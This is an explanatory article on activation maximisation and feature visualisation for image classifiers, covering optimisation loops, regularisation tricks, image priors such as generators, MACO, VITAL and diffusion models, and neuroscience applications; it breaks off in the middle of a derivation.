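# Activation maximisation and feature visualisation: how pictures show what a network unit or direction responds to

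## What does it mean to show what a unit or a direction responds to?

Activation maximisation and feature visualisation use pictures to show what the inner parts of an image-processing neural network respond to. Such a network turns an image into many thousands of unlabelled numbers. In activation maximisation, a researcher picks one of these numbers and alters an image, usually starting from random noise, until that number is as high as possible. Feature visualisation is a looser term that covers any picture made to show what a number inside the network stands for, though in most papers the picture comes from activation maximisation.

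In a classic experiment of the 1950s, Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat images on a screen while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that responded strongly to edges at a particular orientation. Neuroscientists call the images that strongly excite a cell its preferred stimuli. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, present activation maximisation as the same search applied to artificial networks, with the advantage that a computer can build the stimulus from scratch. A preferred stimulus shows only what excites a cell or unit strongly. Both also give weak and moderate responses, and anyone who wants pictures of those has to decide which activation levels to show and how far apart to space them.

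### Layers, units and activations

An image classifier takes in the pixels of a picture and returns a score for each category on a fixed list. It does this through a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers from those in the layer before. Much of the research uses InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), which won the classification task of a 2014 contest built on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) found textures and simple patterns in its early layers, things like eyes and leaves in the middle ones, and concepts close to the output categories at the end.

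A unit in such a layer multiplies each number in a small patch of the previous layer by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant. This total is the pre-activation. In InceptionV1, a rule called ReLU then replaces any negative total with zero, and the resulting number is the activation.

A convolutional network such as InceptionV1 applies the same weights at every position in the image, so one photograph yields hundreds of activations for the same filter. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) picture a layer as a block of numbers in which two dimensions give the position and the third gives the channel, meaning the filter that produced the number. A "unit" can be either a single neuron at one position or a whole channel. In papers, 3b:379 means channel 379 of the layer mixed3b.

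A unit's receptive field is the part of the image that can affect its activation. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Araujo et al., 2019) gives the mathematics for calculating its size. The first layer of InceptionV1 uses filters 7 pixels wide, applied every 2 pixels, so a filter 3 units wide placed directly on top of that layer would draw on a square of 11 by 11 pixels. Receptive fields grow from layer to layer, and a picture of what a unit in an early layer responds to shows only a small patch.

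### Directions and coordinates

If a layer had only two units, A and B, a patch of an image might give an activation of 3 for A and 1 for B. Together these make the activation vector (3, 1). If we plot A along one axis and B along the other, the patch becomes a point on a plane, which is the layer's activation space. A real layer has far more axes, perhaps 512, so we can't draw its space, but the arithmetic is the same.

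A direction is an arrow in this space, and one writes it down as a weight for each unit. Let the weights be 0.8 for A and 0.6 for B, which gives the arrow a length of 1 (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). The coordinate of the patch along this direction is the weighted sum of its activations:

0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 3.0

The coordinate is the dot product h · v, where h is the activation vector and v is the direction. If the weights are (1, 0), the coordinate is A's activation. A single unit is therefore a direction with one non-zero weight, so everything that holds for directions also holds for units.

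*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) adopted this geometry because units seldom work alone. Carter and colleagues compare units to the letters of the alphabet. The 26 letters are enough to write English, but someone who wants to know what English can express should look at words.

Different vectors can have the same coordinate along a direction. The vectors (3, 1), (1.8, 2.6) and (3.75, 0) all have a coordinate of 3.0 along the direction above, although B is the more active unit in the second and outputs nothing in the third. In a layer of 512 units, vectors that share a coordinate can still differ in 511 other dimensions.

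The meaning of a zero coordinate also depends on convention. Some methods for finding directions, such as principal component analysis, first subtract the average activation vector. If that average were (1, 0.5), its coordinate along the direction would be 1.1, and subtracting it would move the patch's coordinate from 3.0 to 1.9. A coordinate of zero would then mean "average" instead of "no activation".

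### Tuning curves and tuning dimensions

Neuroscientists have long described cells by their tuning curves. *Integrated open-source software for multiscale electrophysiology* defines a tuning curve as the relation between an experimental variable, such as the orientation of a stimulus, and a measure of neural activity, such as a neuron's average firing rate.

The method applies directly to artificial units. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) studies ten units of mixed3b that respond to curved edges. Each unit's response peaks at one preferred orientation, and as one unit's response falls, another's rises. Tuning curves can also be plotted for combinations of units. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) does this for weighted combinations, one of which responds to fine texture and another to coarse. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) plots them for learned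 directions, some of which respond to curves at orientations that fall in a gap between those of the single units. *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Wei, 2021) gives the general reason that this is possible. A neuron's tuning curve is the projection of the whole set of response patterns onto one axis, and a different axis gives a different curve.

Suppose that unit A in the two-unit layer responds most to horizontal lines and unit B to vertical ones, and that a line turns from horizontal to vertical in four steps.

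| Orientation of the line | A | B | Coordinate along (0.8, 0.6) | Coordinate along (0.8, −0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 4 | 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 30° | 3 | 1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 60° | 1 | 3 | 2.6 | −1.0 |
| 90° | 0 | 4 | 2.4 | −2.4 |

As the line turns, the coordinate along (0.8, 0.6) hardly changes, while the coordinate along (0.8, −0.6) falls from 3.2 to −2.4. The second direction accounts for 98 per cent of the variance in the two units' activations.

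Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, define a tuning dimension as an attribute of the stimulus, such as orientation, that explains a large part of how the activations in a group of neurons vary. They then treat each direction that their method finds as a tuning dimension, which conflates a property of images with a set of weights. A person has to judge from pictures whether a given direction follows a single attribute, and Dey and colleagues warn that people more readily notice the changes they already expect.

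Some attributes cannot fit a straight line. Rotating a curve through 360 degrees returns it to its starting orientation, so the activations of the ten curve units trace a loop, and any one direction can follow only part of it. Carter and colleagues found paths along which the number of people in the frame or the blur of a plant changes steadily, but they drew those paths on a two-dimensional map of activation space and did not know how the paths run through the full space.

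### Three ways to make a direction visible

The simplest way to show what a unit or direction responds to is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and keep the patches that produce the activation of interest. These natural examples show what the unit or direction responds to in practice. *Feature Visualization* points out that a researcher can pick them from the whole range of activations, but many take only the strongest. Nguyen and colleagues note that the usual top nine images may all show one type of stimulus when the unit responds to several, and *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) adds that a high cut-off can make a layer look uninterpretable even when its lower activations are interpretable.

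Natural examples also mix the cause of a unit's response with whatever happens to accompany it. If a photograph of a bird on a branch excites a unit, a viewer can't tell from that photograph whether the unit responded to the bird or the branch. Plain drawn curves excite unit 3b:379 very strongly, but many of the photographs that most excite it show clocks, so a viewer could easily mistake it for a clock detector.

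An optimised image deals with that problem. Gradient ascent searches for the image x that maximises the coordinate h(x) · v by repeatedly making small changes to the pixels that increase it. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* argues that this establishes a causal link, since every pixel that has changed from the initial noise changed because it made the unit more active. That is a little too strong, because researchers nearly always add an image prior, a constraint that keeps the result close to natural images, and the prior also changes pixels. Still, a clock that merely accompanies the curve will appear in the picture only if it raises the activation or the prior favours it.

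Optimisation shows only one extreme of the range of responses, or both if the researcher also minimises. For the direction (0.8, −0.6) in the table, the maximum is a horizontal line, and nobody who saw only that line would guess that the direction is about turning. Cammarata and colleagues suggest that a unit might also respond weakly to a second class of stimulus that never appears at the peak. Even at the peak, one image can mislead. *Feature Visualization* describes a unit whose optimised image resembles the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. More varied optimised images, together with natural examples, showed that the unit responds mostly to fur texture, and one of the photographs that activated it was of a spoon.

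The remaining way is to show a row of pictures. The researcher chooses several coordinates along the direction, called the sampling grid, and makes or finds an image for each. Dey and colleagues did this for the first layer of InceptionV1 with 32 points per direction. Along one direction, vertical edges became closer together. Along another, the dark and light sides of an edge swapped places. A single image from the top of either row would have shown a pattern of edges, but not which property of the pattern changes along the direction.

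A row of pictures is a tuning curve with the axes exchanged. To draw a tuning curve, the experimenter chooses an attribute, varies it and records the response, whereas with a row the experimenter varies the response and sees which attribute changes. This makes the method attractive for layers where no one has a good guess about the attribute beforehand. However, a viewer has to name the attribute afterwards, and may see a trend in a run of unrelated images. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) checked for this by asking people to tell a correctly ordered row from a shuffled one.

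Fixing one coordinate leaves the other 511 free, so two neighbouring pictures in a row may differ in any of those as well as in the one under study. The row also does not show changes that happen between two grid points or beyond the last one.

### Most activations lie near zero

How much a grid misses depends on where the activations fall, and finding that out requires a representative sample. Carter and colleagues ran a million random ImageNet photographs through InceptionV1 and recorded the activation vector at one random position in each, away from the edges. Dey and colleagues used the same procedure and explain that recording only from the centre would favour whatever tends to appear in the middle of photographs.

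Cammarata and colleagues examined the distribution of activations for 3b:379. The unit's pre-activation averages about −200, and it produces a positive activation in only 11 per cent of cases. Among those, frequency falls exponentially as the activation rises, so strong activations are very rare. Yet some of the drawn curves push the unit to 24 standard deviations above its average over the dataset. In a normal distribution, values even 5 standard deviations above the average or higher occur only about once in 3.5 million draws.

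This unit is a simple case. Cammarata and colleagues credit Brice Menard with observing that many neurons' activations follow an exponential distribution, and Dey and colleagues report that most of the activations they collected were zero or near zero. Along directions from principal or independent component analysis, the coordinate can be negative or positive, so a row has two ends, which Dey and colleagues interpret as opposite concepts on either side of the average.

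Suppose the positive activations of a unit like 3b:379 follow an exponential distribution over their whole range, with average s. A share e^(−t/s) of them then exceeds any value t. Only one patch in ten thousand would exceed 7s, and the highest value in a sample of a million patches would be around 12s, but half of the positive activations would be below 0.7s. Including the patches that ReLU sets to zero, roughly 94 per cent of all patches would be in the lowest 6 per cent of the range. Points spaced evenly between zero and the maximum would therefore fall almost entirely where there is hardly any data, while points spaced to follow the data would nearly all lie near zero.

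The highest observed activation depends on how many photographs the researcher used, as well as on the unit. Under the same assumption, a sample ten times as large would raise it by about 2.3s, so a row that ends at this maximum would end at a higher activation.

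## How is an image optimised to excite a unit?

A search through photographs can't find an activation higher than the highest one in the collection. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, saw no need for that limit and searched among all possible images instead. They called the method activation maximisation and wrote its objective as

x* = argmax a(x), with ‖x‖ = ρ

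Here x is the image as a list of pixel values, a(x) is the activation of the chosen unit, and x* is the image that makes a(x) as high as possible. The network's weights stay fixed. The condition ‖x‖ = ρ fixes the norm of x, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. Without this condition, increasing the contrast alone would often raise the activation.

### The loop

The search relies on the gradient ∂a/∂x, which has one number for each pixel: the rate at which the activation rises as that pixel's value increases. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes how to change a network's weights during training, can compute this gradient too. Each step then moves the image a little way along it:

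x ← x + η ∂a/∂x

The step size η is a small number that the researcher picks by trial. The full loop in Erhan and colleagues runs as follows:

1. Give every pixel a random value between 0 and 1.
2. Run the image through the network to get a(x).
3. Compute the gradient of a(x) with respect to the pixels.
4. Add η times the gradient to the image.
5. Rescale the image to the average length of the images in the dataset.
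6. Go back to step 2, and stop when the activation hardly rises any more.

Many later versions simply run for a fixed number of steps.

Erhan and colleagues maximised the pre-activation, and there is good reason to do the same with ReLU units. Where a ReLU outputs zero, the gradient of its output is also zero, so gradient ascent on the output can't change an image that starts there. This is a real risk for a neuron that is mostly inactive, such as the curve unit 3b:379.

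### A unit simple enough to solve by hand

A unit with weights w = (3, 4) responds to a two-pixel image x with activation a(x) = w · x = 3x₁ + 4x₂. This dot product equals ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between w and x. Since ‖w‖ = 5, fixing the image's length ‖x‖ at 10 makes the activation 50 cos θ, which peaks at 50 when x points the same way as w. The optimal image is therefore x* = (6, 8), a scaled copy of w. For the same reason, the optimised image for a first-layer unit is a picture of its filter.

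The loop converges to the same image. The gradient of a linear unit is w everywhere, so with η = 1 each step adds (3, 4) and then shrinks the image back to length 10. If the image starts at (10, 0), the activation rises from 30 to 40.4, 45.6 and 48.0 in three steps.

Some researchers penalise the image's length instead of fixing it. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, maximised a class score minus λ‖x‖², starting from an all-zero image. For the linear unit, this gives x* = w/(2λ), which is again the filter, with lower contrast for larger λ.

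Deeper units have no such formula, because the gradient changes as the image changes. Suppose a second-layer unit adds the outputs of two ReLU units, one with weights (3, 4) and the other with weights (−2.4, −3.2). The second ReLU unit responds to the negative of the same pattern, 20 per cent less strongly. Among images of length 10, the second-layer unit's activation has two peaks, 50 at (6, 8) and 40 at (−6, −8). An ascent that starts at (−10, 0) ends on the lower peak, since any route to the higher one goes downhill at some point. A real unit combines thousands of such outputs, and its activation can have many local maxima.

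Erhan and colleagues expected this to cause trouble and were surprised when it didn't. They worked with small networks trained on handwritten digits and on patches of natural images 12 pixels square. For units in the third layer, most of the nine random starts led to roughly the same pattern, with similar final activations. But on patches 20 pixels square, the ascent no longer converged on a single pattern. They suspected that the method had worked on the smaller images because they were simple.

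### Which number to maximise

The loop works for any number that the network computes from the image, as long as that number has a gradient. *Feature Visualization* compares five such numbers.

| Objective | What the ascent maximises | What the picture tends to contain |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | One filter's activation at one position | One pattern, inside the receptive field |
| Channel | One filter's activations over all positions | The pattern repeated across the image |
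| Layer | The sum of the squares of all activations in a layer | An exaggeration of whatever already excites the layer |
| Class score | The output for one class before the softmax | Evidence for the class |
| Class probability | The output for one class after the softmax | Evidence for the class, or a lack of evidence for the others |

DeepDream, a technique known for its hallucinatory pictures, uses the layer objective. This objective squares the activations, so the units that are already most active have the most influence on the image. *Feature Visualization* uses the channel objective for most of its pictures.

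The last two rows are related by the softmax, which turns the class scores S into probabilities by the formula p_c = e^(S_c) / Σ e^(S_k). If three classes have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the first has a probability of 0.67. Lowering the other two scores to −3 and −4 raises that probability to 0.99, although the first score hasn't changed. Optimising the probability can therefore make "ladybird" more probable without making the image look more like a ladybird. Simonyan and colleagues used the scores for this reason, and when they tried the probabilities, the pictures were less clear. *Feature Visualization* also reports better pictures from the scores but presents the reason as less certain, and suggests that the softmax may simply be harder to optimise through.

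Optimising the score also has a drawback. Nguyen and colleagues point out that an image optimised for "hartebeest" will probably excite the "impala" output too, perhaps even more strongly, because the two antelopes look alike. The softmax compares each output with the others, so it is better for finding what distinguishes a unit, while the score is better for finding what excites it.

### Why plain ascent produces noise

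The loop described so far gives poor pictures on a modern classifier. Nguyen and colleagues show an image made to excite the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier. The network classifies the image as a bell pepper, but a person sees only coloured static. Patterns like this, where brightness changes sharply from one pixel to the next, are called high-frequency.

The noise comes partly from how the gradient travels back to the pixels. InceptionV1 applies 7-pixel-wide filters at every second pixel, so pixels along a row are covered alternately by three and four placements of the filter, and in two dimensions each pixel is covered by 9, 12 or 16. A pixel's gradient is the sum of the contributions from all these placements, so it tends to be larger at some pixels than at their neighbours, in a regular grid. Max pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in each small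 area, adds to the unevenness because the gradient passes back only to the position that held that activation, as Simonyan and colleagues show in their derivation. Each optimisation step adds a little of this pattern to the image. *Feature Visualization* identifies strided filters and pooling as an important part of the explanation but says the noise is not fully understood.

The rest is related to adversarial examples, images altered very slightly so that a network misclassifies them. They are made in almost the same way as activation maximisation images, except that the process starts from a photograph. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a school bus that a network labels an ostrich after such a change. A colour image 224 pixels square has about 150,000 values, and changes too small to notice in each can add up to a large change in activation. From this point of view, a search that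 produces static has succeeded in finding an image with a high activation, but that image is unlike the images the network is given in use.

### Penalties and blurring

The most direct remedy is to charge the image for roughness. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, a method for finding and editing features in image classifiers, subtracts both a penalty on large pixel values and a penalty on total variation:

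TV(x) = Σ √[(x_{i+1,j} − x_{i,j})² + (x_{i,j+1} − x_{i,j})²]

Each term in the sum compares a pixel with the one below it and the one to its right. On a patch 8 pixels square, the sum is 49 × √2, or about 69, for a checkerboard of zeros and ones, but only 7 for a patch that is black on the left and white on the right. The penalty is therefore small for a single clean edge, but nearly as large for fine stripes or fur as for noise, even when the unit responds to stripes or fur.

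Blurring suppresses fine detail without an explicit penalty. In the form that Nguyen and colleagues give, each step slightly blurs the image and then adds the gradient, so fine detail survives only if the gradient keeps restoring it. Blurring also weakens real edges. A bilateral filter reduces this effect somewhat because it smooths within regions but not across strong edges.

### Moving the image

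Another remedy is to shift, scale or rotate the image at random before each step, so that the ascent maximises the average activation over many slightly different views. Noise that exploits the filter grid depends on exact alignment. If the image moves by one pixel, the checkerboard's bright squares land where the dark ones were, so a pattern that raised the activation in one step may lower it in the next. An eye or a curve still excites the unit after a small shift. *Feature Visualization* reports that even small movements help a great deal, especially when combined with a method that reduces high frequencies.

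The movements have to be small, because an image optimised to excite a curve detector at every angle would no longer show which orientation the detector responds to most strongly.

### Climbing in a different coordinate system

The remaining classical technique keeps the same objective but changes the variables that the ascent adjusts. Any image is a sum of waves, from broad ones that span the picture to fine ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. The ascent can adjust the strengths z of these waves instead of the pixel values, and compute the image as x = F⁻¹(s · z), where F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, which adds the waves up. The factor s is smaller for finer waves, roughly matching how much weaker they are in photographs.

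Suppose the scaling factor s is 1 for a broad wave and 0.1 for one ten times finer, and that adding the same amount of either wave to the image would raise the activation equally. By the chain rule, the gradient for the fine wave's strength is ten times smaller. The resulting change in strength is multiplied by s again when the image is formed, so the fine wave grows 100 times more slowly. *Towards Distributed Neural Architectures* (2025) describes this as a lower effective learning rate for high frequencies. Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step for each variable to the recent size of its gradients, largely removes the first factor of ten but not the second.

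All of this comes from the factor s. A Fourier transform alone only rotates the axes, which doesn't change the path of plain gradient ascent. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) credit the Fourier form itself with suppressing noise, but their pseudocode has no such factor. If the pseudocode is complete, their cleaner pictures must come more from the random movements they also apply.

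Colours get similar treatment. The red, green and blue values of a pixel tend to rise and fall together in photographs. *Feature Visualization* measures these correlations in the training set and removes them with a Cholesky decomposition, a standard way of factoring a table of correlations. For example, suppose red and green have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9. A gradient that would have raised both by 1 now raises both by 1.9, while one that would have raised red by 1 and lowered green by 1 now changes each by only 0.1. As a result, the optimiser changes brightness more quickly than it produces garish colour contrasts.

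As long as s is never zero, the wave strengths can describe every image that pixels can, so the maxima are the same images in both descriptions. But the ascent takes a different route, which changes the local maximum it is likely to reach. *Feature Visualization* leaves open whether the technique only speeds up the ascent or also leads to a better maximum. The pictures kept improving as the number of steps grew exponentially, so the ascent had not converged, yet the technique reduced noise even without any other remedies.

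Later experience suggests that part of the benefit comes from delaying high frequencies. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that on vision transformers, newer networks that process an image as a grid of patches, high frequencies eventually appear and make the pictures unreadable. Its remedy is to fix the strength of each wave at a value typical of natural images and adjust only the wave's position, which is already a fairly strong image prior.

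### A published recipe

*Feature Visualization* gives its settings in full. Unless it states otherwise, it optimises each image for 2,560 steps with Adam at a learning rate of 0.05, in the Fourier form with decorrelated colours. At every step it applies these transformations in order:

- pad the image by 16 pixels, to avoid artefacts at the edges
- shift it by up to 16 pixels
- scale it by 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05, picked at random
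- rotate it by a whole number of degrees between −5 and 5
- shift it again by up to 8 pixels
- crop off the padding

Recent work uses similar methods. Zhu and Cangelosi use 1,000 optimisation steps for three convolutional networks and a vision transformer. Flovik pads and shifts the image in much the same way, but optimises pixels directly and relies on the two penalties for smoothness. These choices affect the result, so two pictures of the same unit may differ because of their settings.

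### Causes, and the problem of the single picture

*Feature Visualization* places the methods for reducing noise in an optimised image on a scale. At one end is ascent with no constraint, which produces adversarial noise. At the other is a search through photographs, which contain accidental correlations. Every constraint that makes the image more natural moves it towards the photographs and makes it harder to distinguish what excites the unit from what merely appears alongside it. Penalties and small shifts have little of this effect, while a learned image prior has much more.

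Optimisation is also more flexible than searching a fixed collection of images. For example, *Feature Visualization* maximises the sum of two channels, one that responds to mosaics and one that responds to black and white, and produces a black-and-white mosaic.

A single image may still show only one facet of a unit, as with the fur unit that looked like a detector of dogs' heads. Rerunning the optimisation doesn't reliably reveal other facets, because different random starts often lead to similar images, as Nguyen and colleagues note. *Feature Visualization* optimises several images at once and adds a term that favours differences between them. The term compares which channels are active together in each image, regardless of where, so two images with the same textures in different places count as alike. For one channel of layer mixed5a, the method produced several kinds of ball. For channel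 55 of mixed4e, it produced cats, foxes and cars, which suggests that the channel has no single meaning.

This pressure sometimes adds details unrelated to the unit, such as eyes, and it may mix types that a person would keep apart, such as footballs and golf balls.

### Where the method is used now

In 2025 and 2026 the target is often a direction found by a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active directions out of a large learned set. The optimisation loop hardly changes, because the autoencoder's output for a direction also has a gradient. Flovik applied the loop to ResNet-18, a convolutional classifier, and for one direction the noise turned first into circles and then into the dimpled surface of a golf ball. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) trained one autoencoder on three vision networks and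 optimised a separate image in each network for the same shared feature, so a reader can compare the three images for a feature such as "curves". *ADAPT* (2026) applies the idea to language models by searching for a prompt that maximises a feature. The plain update rule doesn't work there, because words can't change by small amounts as pixels can.

Neuroscientists use the method on models of the brain. They record neurons' responses to many images, train a network to predict those responses, and optimise images to maximise the predicted response. *The functional organization of retinal input to the mouse superior colliculus* does this with short videos and limits each video's norm ‖x‖ to 50, much as Erhan and colleagues fixed the norm of their images. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* also minimises the predicted response to find the images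 that excite neurons in macaque visual cortex least.

Brain studies can test an optimised image by showing it to a person or an animal, a check that work on artificial networks usually lacks. An image that exploits a quirk of the model should fail this test. In *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, Shinkle and Lescroart (2025) predicted fMRI responses as a weighted sum of about 78,000 activations from InceptionV3, a successor of InceptionV1, so their target was a direction spread over many layers. They subtracted the average weights of all the target regions from each region's weights, so that each image would show what sets its region apart, and then showed the images to two people in a scanner. For both people, four of the five regions responded more to the images made for them than to those made for other regions. The difference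 was statistically significant in three regions for one person, but only in a face-selective region for the other.

Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, tested many more cells and also addressed the problem of the single picture. For each neuron they made 20 images that differed as much as possible, each with a predicted response at least 85 per cent as strong as the best image's response. When they showed these images to the mice, 500 neurons responded on average 75 per cent as strongly as they did to the best image. They also ran 41 million crops of photographs through the model. Only 0.006 per cent reached the 85 per cent mark, and for nearly two-thirds of the neurons they found no more than 20 such crops.

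## How much of the picture comes from the image prior?

On recent networks, blurring, penalties and small random shifts are often not enough to make an optimised image readable. Stronger priors make the image look more like a photograph, but more of what a viewer sees may then come from the prior rather than the unit.

In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues separate the two influences by writing each step of the ascent as

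x ← x + ε₁ ∂log p(y|x)/∂x + ε₂ ∂log p(x)/∂x + noise

Here p(y|x) is the softmax probability of the chosen unit within its layer, and p(x) is the probability that the prior assigns to the image. The first term makes the unit more active relative to the others in its layer, the second makes the image more typical, and the noise makes repeated runs differ. Plain ascent sets ε₂ = 0, which is equivalent to using a prior that gives static and photographs the same probability.

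Even a simple prior can hide what a unit responds to. The linear unit with weights (3, 4) had the optimised image (6, 8) at a fixed length, with the second pixel a third brighter than the first. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be alike, so let the prior be a Gaussian centred on zero in which both pixels have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9. Maximising w · x + log p(x) then gives

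x* = Σw = (3 + 0.9 × 4, 0.9 × 3 + 4) = (6.6, 6.7)

where Σ is the table of variances and covariances. The second pixel is now only 1.5 per cent brighter, and a viewer would see an even patch. Colour decorrelation changes only the route of the ascent, but here the maximum itself has moved.

### A generator as the prior

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, stopped adjusting pixels and adjusted the input of a generator instead. A generator is a network that turns a list of numbers, called a code, into an image. Theirs had learned to rebuild ImageNet photographs from the 4,096 activations of a late layer of CaffeNet. Its training rewarded images that matched the original in pixels and in CaffeNet's activations, and that a second network couldn't tell from real photographs. The ascent looks for the code

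y* = argmax a(G(y)) − λ‖y‖, with λ = 0.005

where G is the generator. The weights of both networks stay fixed, and each number in the code has to stay within a range based on its values for real images. The ascent can therefore reach only images that the generator can draw.

The pictures looked far more lifelike than earlier ones, which raised the question of how much they reflected the network being studied and how much the generator. To find out, Nguyen and colleagues trained three more networks of CaffeNet's design on 2,000 classes each. Half the classes held ordinary ImageNet photographs, and the other half held altered copies. For one network they cut the copies into quarters and reassembled them at random, for another they swapped the colour channels, and for the third they blurred the copies. Using the same generator as before, they got pictures for the altered classes that were cut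 up, wrongly coloured or washed out.

So the generator doesn't force every picture to look like a normal photograph. But the test covered only output units and three coarse alterations, and the researchers judged the results by eye. It can't settle smaller questions, such as whether the "lawn mower" unit responds to grass. The researchers use this example themselves, arguing that grass in the unit's image makes it more likely that the unit does. Yet the generator learned from photographs in which mowers usually stand on grass, so a number in the code that represents mowers may also add some grass to the picture.

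There are two other reasons to interpret these pictures with caution. First, the settings used to make them were chosen by random search for the best-looking images, and there was no correlation between how active a unit was and how recognisable its picture was. Second, the pictures were worse for GoogLeNet than for CaffeNet, and worse again for ResNet-50, whose design is further from CaffeNet's. Either the generator suits CaffeNet best or the gradient travels less well through deeper networks. Either way, a muddled picture of a ResNet unit is poor evidence that the unit has learned something muddled.

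### Fixing the strength of every wave

Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, object that with a generator nobody can disentangle the network's contribution from the prior's. Their method, MACO, needs no second network. Like the remedy in *Sparks of Explainability*, it adjusts only the position of each wave, called its phase φ. The strength, or magnitude, stays at its average r over a set of natural images, such as ImageNet, and the objective is

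φ* = argmax E[a(τ(F⁻¹(r e^(iφ))))]

E is the average over random changes τ, which add a little noise and crop the image to about a quarter of its size. The method varies phase because, in experiments, people relied mainly on phase to recognise objects. Erhan and colleagues fixed the image's norm as a whole. Fixing the magnitude at each frequency also fixes the norm, because the magnitudes determine it.

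Fel and colleagues used three classifiers to compare MACO with the older Fourier method on 500 class scores. Six other classifiers then assigned the intended class to between 48 and 97 per cent of the MACO pictures and between 20 and 64 per cent of the Fourier pictures. This is some evidence that the pictures show more than the quirks of a single network, although classifiers trained on similar photographs may share quirks.

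They also measured how much the realism lowers the class score. On FlexiViT, a vision transformer, removing the crops and the noise more than doubled the average score, from 5.05 to 11.7, but made the pictures less realistic. The FID, a measure of how far a set of images is from real ones, rose from 208 to 325.

MACO's main bias is that it gives every picture the same mixture of coarse and fine detail, whatever the unit. Regular stripes concentrate their energy in a few waves, and a plain surface has almost none outside the constant term, so MACO can draw neither cleanly. If a unit responds best to plain stripes, its picture must contain other material as well, because MACO fixes the spectrum to ImageNet's average. Fel and colleagues accept that an informative picture may sometimes need an unnatural spectrum, and that it would then score lower on their own measures.

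A natural spectrum doesn't guarantee that the picture captures the features behind a network's prediction, either. In *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) used MACO to maximise the summed activation of the six units that contributed most to a prediction. They then used a top-1 accuracy measure to test whether the images kept the features behind that prediction. ResNet-50 scored 0.92, but a vision transformer scored only 0.11. The transformer's score rose to 0.99 when they optimised sparse autoencoder directions instead of single units. The prior was the same throughout, so the improvement came from the choice of target.

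### Matching real images layer by layer

*VITAL* (2025) draws on photographs much more directly. It picks 50 reference images and optimises a new image until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as theirs. For an output unit, the references are random training images of the class. For a hidden unit, they are the 50 patches that activate it most, with at most one from each photograph.

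The loss compares sorted activations. Suppose a channel has four positions and its activations, sorted and averaged over the references, are 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 4. If the new image gives 0, 3, 1 and 2, the loss pairs its largest value with 4, its second largest with 1.5, and so on, so the targets are 0, 4, 0.5 and 1.5. The loss is the mean squared difference, here 0.375. Position doesn't affect the loss, so the parts of the image can be arranged freely.

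CLIP, a model that matches images with text, identified the correct class in 67 per cent of the pictures VITAL made for ResNet-50, 13 per cent of MACO's and 69 per cent of real photographs. In tests on 90 hidden units, VITAL's pictures activated the units slightly more on average than the 50 photographs that activated each unit most, while MACO's activated them less.

A weakness is that, for an output unit, the reference photographs show what the class looks like, including features the network may not use. An optional step reduces this problem by weighting each activation by its contribution to the class score. When *VITAL* applied this step to "agaric", a kind of mushroom, little remained except the cap and the colour of its spores. The stem had come from the photographs and contributed little to the classification. *VITAL* presents the choice as a trade-off between a picture that people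 understand and one that is faithful to the network.

A further experiment added images from outside the class to the references:

| Outside images added | Classified correctly by ResNet-50 | Recognised by CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.90% | 66.62% |
| 5 | 99.97% | 61.03% |
| 10 | 99.83% | 56.20% |
| 20 | 99.93% | 47.30% |

*VITAL* interprets the gradual decline as a sign of robustness. But the table also shows that the references can change how a picture looks without changing how the network classifies it. Checking that the classification is correct therefore won't detect foreign material in the picture.

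### Steering a diffusion model

A diffusion model is a network that turns random noise into an image by removing a little noise at a time, often guided by a text prompt. DiffExplainer, by Pennisi and colleagues, and DEXTER, by Carnemolla and colleagues, both from 2025, use such a model as the prior. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, give their shared objective as

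c* = argmax E[s(x)], with x drawn from p(x|c)

Here c is the prompt in numerical form, s is the activation or class score under study, and p(x|c) is the distribution of images that the diffusion model makes from the prompt. The diffusion model stays fixed, and the search changes only c.

Every picture therefore has to be one that a prompt can produce. This works better for a class such as "tiger" than for a texture with no name, where the search can only find the nearest thing that a prompt can describe. The diffusion model then adds whatever usually goes with that prompt.

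Zhou and colleagues propose EnergyDPS, which does without the prompt. Their principle is to change the distribution of natural images p as little as possible while raising the average activation to a chosen level m:

minimise KL(q‖p) = E_q[log(q(x)/p(x))], subject to E_q[s(x)] ≥ m

The KL divergence is zero if q equals p, and it grows as q favours images that are rare under p. The constraint is "soft" because only the average has to reach m, and single images may fall below it. Setting the derivative to zero gives log(q/p) = βs plus a constant, so the solution is

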